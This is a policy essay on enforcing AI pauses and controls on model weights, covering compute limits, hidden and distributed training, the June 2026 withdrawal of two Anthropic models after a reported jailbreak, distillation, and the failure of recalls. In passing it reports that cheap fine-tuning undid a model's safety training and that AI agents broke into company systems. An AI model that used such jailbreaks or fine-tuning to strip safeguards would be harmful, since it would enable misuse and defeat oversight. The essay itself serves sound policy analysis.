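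A group with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the MIRI limit in about a month, and satellites would probably not find the chips. The same group would need ten months to exceed the higher limit in the pause-button proposal, which would give informants and investigators much more time. The lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but governments could enforce it only with good records of who has the chips.

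Investigators also have to be quick. CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before anyone announced the increase. Even a two-month search would be too slow to stop 10,000 chips from reaching either limit.

Better training methods will make the search harder. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 370 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of seven. The MIRI draft also bans research because of advances like these.

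That part of the ban would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview and keep track of. They also expect most researchers to obey the law and want paid jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing the work would stop much of it. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI. Finding them would be more like finding home brewers during Prohibition than inspecting a distillery.

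### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data, so the groups can be in different places and connect over the internet.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in several countries. Training used a trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10²² FLOP. A larger project in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That works out at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the MIRI limit. Both runs were public and far smaller than those used to train the leading models, so they do not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way in secret.

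Spreading chips across many sites would hide them from satellites more easily than from other kinds of investigation. A hundred sites with 100 chips each would have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but none would stand out from the air. A secret project would still have to buy 10,000 chips, and it would need more buildings, deliveries and technicians than a single data centre, which would create more records and involve more people who might reveal it.

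The MIRI draft tries to close the legal gap by treating chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, even in different buildings. This would make it illegal to divide a large cluster into small ones, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that training across separate sites could eventually run on consumer graphics cards, which its analysis does not cover. Millions of people own those cards, so a register of them would have the same problems as a gun register.

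### Is stopping AI easier than regulating it?

Some supporters of a halt argue that it would be easier to enforce than ordinary regulation. If governments allow some AI development, inspectors have to distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing. Rival countries also have to agree on what counts as safe, and developers can design their models to pass the tests. A complete halt avoids most of these problems because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Checking that a chip is switched off is also easier than checking what it is computing.

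This is a good argument for simple rules, but it applies best to a much harsher ban than the MIRI draft. The draft lets people keep their chips and run existing models, so inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. A country that abandoned the agreement could also start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. This harsher ban would be easier to inspect, but the public and the state would be less willing to accept it because it would take away AI services that people already use and destroy a very valuable industry.

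Rivals might also carry on while others stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, developers in other countries might take a couple of years to catch up. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) also argues that a one-sided slowdown would not work.

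The United States may be able to slow AI development somewhat without falling behind China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a lead of a few months. If both countries used 64% of their computing power to make models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and the United States then cut its share to 15%, it would still have about twice as much as China for this work. But several American companies compete for their country's computing power, and Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its chips. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. These arguments make a limited American slowdown look feasible, but they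 do not support a unilateral halt lasting decades.

Companies would also look for gaps in the legal definitions. The MIRI draft addresses some of these. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The head of the technical body can also tighten a limit for 30 days without waiting for the Executive Council. But the draft mainly restricts training, so a developer could still try to improve an existing model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, but a narrower one could encourage researchers to switch to methods it did not cover.

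Public support for slowing AI development looks strong now. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026, which josefely cites, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. But people want a slowdown for different reasons, including electricity use, job losses and the risk of losing control of AI. Prohibition also began with a mixed coalition, and part of it lost interest once the saloons had closed. Better rules for data centres might satisfy people who mainly worry about their electricity bills. A successful pause could also lose support because people would notice its drawbacks every year but never see the disaster it had prevented.

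Regulation has some of these problems too, but a reporting rule has a higher leakage tolerance than a pause.

### When a government breaks the rules

Fines and prison sentences deter companies but would not deter a government, which controls the police and courts that would have to enforce them. A government can also put chips on a military base, keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace and tell its electricity companies not to share their records. Satellites would still work, but they are least useful for finding small sites.

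Informants therefore become more important. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned many of the details only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. That treaty had no inspection system, so the MIRI draft should do better. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because someone who exposes a secret state project may not be safe at home.

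The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has a better record. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined but later withdrew and tested a bomb. The treaty has probably still limited the number of nuclear states. Scher and colleagues point out that their agreement would have to do much better, because they think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

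The draft relies on the threat of force to deter governments that sanctions cannot. Members would agree in advance not to treat a limited attack on an illegal AI project as an act of aggression. The draft cites precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be much less believable against the two countries with the most computing power. Each would have to believe that it was better off obeying, either because superintelligence would endanger its own people or because the other would notice any cheating and resume development.

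The other country would also need time to react. Under the draft, a government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and then a day to admit inspectors if the Executive Council orders a visit. In those six days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave room for error, so breaking it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system, but nobody knows how much room there is.

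## Controls on model weights

A pause is meant to stop developers from training a dangerous model. Controls on model weights apply once the model exists as a file that someone could steal, rent out or publish. The term covers four different rules.

| Rule | Who must comply | Can anyone undo a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep weights secure | The few developers with weights worth stealing | No, once a thief has a copy |
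| Control over access to a hosted model | The company that runs it | Largely, because the company can cut users off within hours |
| Ban on publishing weights | Any developer able to train a useful model | No |
| Ban on keeping or altering published weights | Everyone with a copy | Only by finding every copy |

### Keeping the file secure

A model with *N* weights stored at *b* bits each takes up *N* × *b*/8 bytes. DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits each, so the file is about 671 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a gigabit-per-second connection can send it in an hour and a half.

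Companies can slow the theft of model weights. In 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At a limit of 10 megabits a second (an invented figure), a thief would need more than six days to send out a file the size of DeepSeek-V3, which would give security staff a chance to notice.

The best-known standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation that identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the most capable governments even when they make the theft a priority. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

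The laws on large developers require much less. California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of protection. They must report a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to state which attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders. It exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download, since attackers could download the more capable model instead.

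Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, just as employers have a reason to report wages. A developer bears the loss if a competitor gets its model. But it has less reason to guard against a terrorist group getting the model, because the public would bear most of the harm.

Neither of two security cases in October 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, is known to have exposed model weights. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. In the other case, the security company Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business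 Systems* (2026) reports that they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme, which Cathedral denied.

The assurances about weights come from the two companies. They may well be right, but the theft of weights is harder to notice than the theft of a chip, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. A regulator that wanted better evidence could hire its own team to attempt a theft, without telling the developer when.

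### The order that withdrew two models

Rules on hosted models are much easier to enforce, as the US government discovered in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company:

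1. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened prosecution.
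2. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.
3. On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
4. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to: look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

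Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable was for the general public, while Mythos lacked some of Fable's safeguards and went to fewer customers.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the partner was apparently Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official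 blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It says the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The two accounts can't both be right about how serious the flaw was, and the letter gave no technical details that might show which one is.

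### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that nobody had ever used the second power to cover every foreigner in the world.

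The larger problem is that export law applies to the "release" of technology, which may not cover access to a hosted model. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably be a release, even inside the United States, but a customer of a hosted model receives only answers to questions and never sees the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

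Commerce could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a compiled program even though an expert might be able to work out its source code. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a release of source code, the possibility of copying a model from its answers should not make access to the model a release either.

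Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might count as technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use controlled goods. But the letter covered all access to the models, and most of that access had nothing to do with cyberattacks. He called the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review's description seems more accurate for a hosted model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the customer's most urgent reason for wanting a ruling.

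When Commerce restricted remote access to chips in November, it applied the licence requirement to the chips, which are plainly exports when they leave the country. In June, it had no physical object to license.

### Why Anthropic obeyed, and at what cost

Although the order's legal basis was doubtful, compliance was almost total. The order bound a single company with a known address, no customer had a copy of the models to keep using, and anyone could check whether the models still responded. Deliberate violations of export law can also bring up to 20 years in prison, a far stronger deterrent than SB 53's fine of $1 million.

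The government had asked Anthropic to block foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic put the number of users in the hundreds of millions. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, and conclude that the ban locked out most of the engineers. This overstates the effect, because the ban did not apply to immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents. However, it did apply to some of the people Anthropic would have needed to fix the flaw.

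OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a request backed by the threat of an export order is in effect a licence. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was content with export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line.

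The government can make a company withdraw a hosted model, but it is less clear that it will do so for the right reasons. In June it was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", and it reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies. These gaps affect enforcement as well as fairness. The government learned of the jailbreak from another company, and companies will be slower to report flaws if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown.

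### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives a rival much of the benefit of a model without its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is a large number for distillation, since DeepSeek had needed only about 800,000 examples to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

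If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale can teach new skills to an already trained model, but it can't replace the earlier training.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, since American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American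 ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The arithmetic above supports the second view, though answers from a stronger model may improve a model far more per token than ordinary text does.

Distillation is not in itself a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, but suing a Chinese company for breach of contract is unlikely to achieve much. In practice, they defend themselves by checking who their customers are and looking for unusual patterns of questions. This is hard because a company can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy access through a reseller, as chip smugglers do. In Anthropic's case, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might have.

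### Limits on publishing weights

The US government came closest to a general rule on weights in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of some advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the export control list. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send those weights to China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or one of its closest allies could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

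The rule did not ban publishing model weights. It exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each time someone published a stronger model, the control would therefore have stopped applying to closed models less powerful than that one. The government of the day seems to have accepted that it could protect weights only while they were secret.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it. The rule therefore offers no evidence on how well companies would have complied.

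A ban on publishing would be simple to enforce against an American company because publication is public. But the strongest open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the order. Z.ai must have started training the model earlier, but it may have chosen the release date in response, and it certainly used the occasion in its marketing.

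They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so the Chinese models' share among all users is probably much lower. Still, the rise fits the warning in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls send buyers to foreign suppliers. This is displacement again, and here the new supplier is outside the reach of American law.

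China could stop its companies from publishing model weights. It already makes them file a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 models had gone through this process by the end of 2025. But Chinese companies gain users and influence abroad by giving their models away, and the government has shown little sign of wanting them to stop.

How much a ban could achieve depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind the best closed models on average. At the end of 2026 the gap is still measured in months, although the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. If the gap is six months, keeping an American model closed delays public access to its abilities by about six months. That could give software companies enough time to fix the flaws a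 new model can find, but it would not prevent anyone from getting those abilities eventually.

Supporters of open release point out that outside researchers can examine an open model in ways its developer might not allow. Hospitals and banks can run one without sending private data to another company. The June order gave supporters another argument, since no government can switch off a model that its users hold. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to consider open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. In 2024, before models became much better at cyberattacks, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, because there was too little evidence that they added much to the risks from closed models and the internet.

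The argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can supervise a published model or undo a mistaken release. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks and shut them down. A developer that publishes its weights cannot detect attacks or shut them down. This argument is strong for a model that would give many people a dangerous new ability, but weak for one that adds little to what they can already download. A rule based on that difference would require someone to test each model before release, including versions deliberately altered in the ways users might alter them.

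### Are weights a form of speech?

An American ban on publishing model weights would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. The government treated encryption as a weapon and told him he needed a licence to publish the source code. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger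 panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final ruling.

*Bernstein* is therefore weaker support for open weights than people often suggest. The withdrawn ruling protected source code because programmers read it to understand each other's ideas, and it did not decide whether compiled programs are protected too. People do not read model weights for that purpose. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason. A research paper explaining how to train a model has a much stronger claim to protection than the weights.

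The long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns raises the same question about files that let a machine do something dangerous. In 2013 the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take its files down. The group sued and lost its first attempt to suspend the order. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states blocked the settlement in court. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's control. Export rules normally do not cover freely available software, but Commerce made an exception for files that are ready to print a gun's frame or receiver, so posting one online requires a licence. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for model weights.

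States have gone further. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed challenged the law. In early 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the group's free-speech claim. It said that the First Amendment does not automatically protect code, and that courts have to look at what the particular code communicates and how people use it. If other courts follow this approach, weights will be easier to regulate than source code.

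The Supreme Court has not decided whether gun files or model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections whether or not weights are speech. In American law, these are usually clear standards, a short deadline for the official decision and quick access to a judge. The June order offered none of them. Including them would slow the government somewhat, but a licensing requirement that a court strikes down after a year would be no protection, because the weights could have spread widely by then.

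### Why recall fails

Developers have already tried to take weights back. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's prompt takedown requests removed only some of the copies. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within hours because the team had skipped a required safety test. Users had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted them elsewhere.

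Popular models spread much further than these did. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Alibaba reported 600 million downloads of its Qwen models by September 2025, and 170,000 modified versions. Downloads overstate the number of holders, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. But even if only 10,000 people kept a banned model and 99.9% of them obeyed an order to delete it, ten copies would remain. Any one of those could be used to replace all the others, so a compliance rate that would make a gun buyback very successful would not be enough to eliminate the model.

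People who alter a model can also remove its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 retraining a Meta model with 70 billion weights (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). Afterwards it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests and was about as capable as before. Other changes are harmless or useful. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that would discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. A ban on altering weights would cover both projects, and the police would have trouble detecting either on a private computer.

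An inspector can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the inspector would need a separate hash for each of 170,000 modified versions. Small models are also easy to hide. One with 32 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. Finding it would require the kind of house searches that the Wickersham Commission ruled out for home brewing.

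Governments ban the possession of some files, notably images of child sexual abuse. Nearly everyone supports that law, online services scan for known images, and courts impose long prison sentences, yet the images still circulate. The law is worth having anyway because each image removed spares a victim some harm. A rule meant to keep a dangerous ability from everyone would fail with far fewer copies in circulation. Many owners of AI models would also see nothing wrong with keeping them. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, which critics said could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime, but Congress did not pass it.

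Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. One chokepoint is the hardware needed to run the largest models, which few people own. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, so most users rent space on a cloud company's machines. A government could order those companies and the main download sites to drop a particular model. Ordinary businesses would then stop using it, though a determined group with its own server would continue.

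Published weights never wear out, but most users abandon a model when a better one appears. The number of copies in use therefore falls faster than the number of guns, and demand for an old model may collapse as demand for CFCs did. This decline offers less protection against someone who wants one particular ability, because an old model that has it will still have it in ten years.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data before they publish a model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with about 7 billion weights. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and they did not acquire much of the dangerous knowledge even after retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. However, they could still use such information if someone supplied it with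 the question. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot change models that people have already downloaded.
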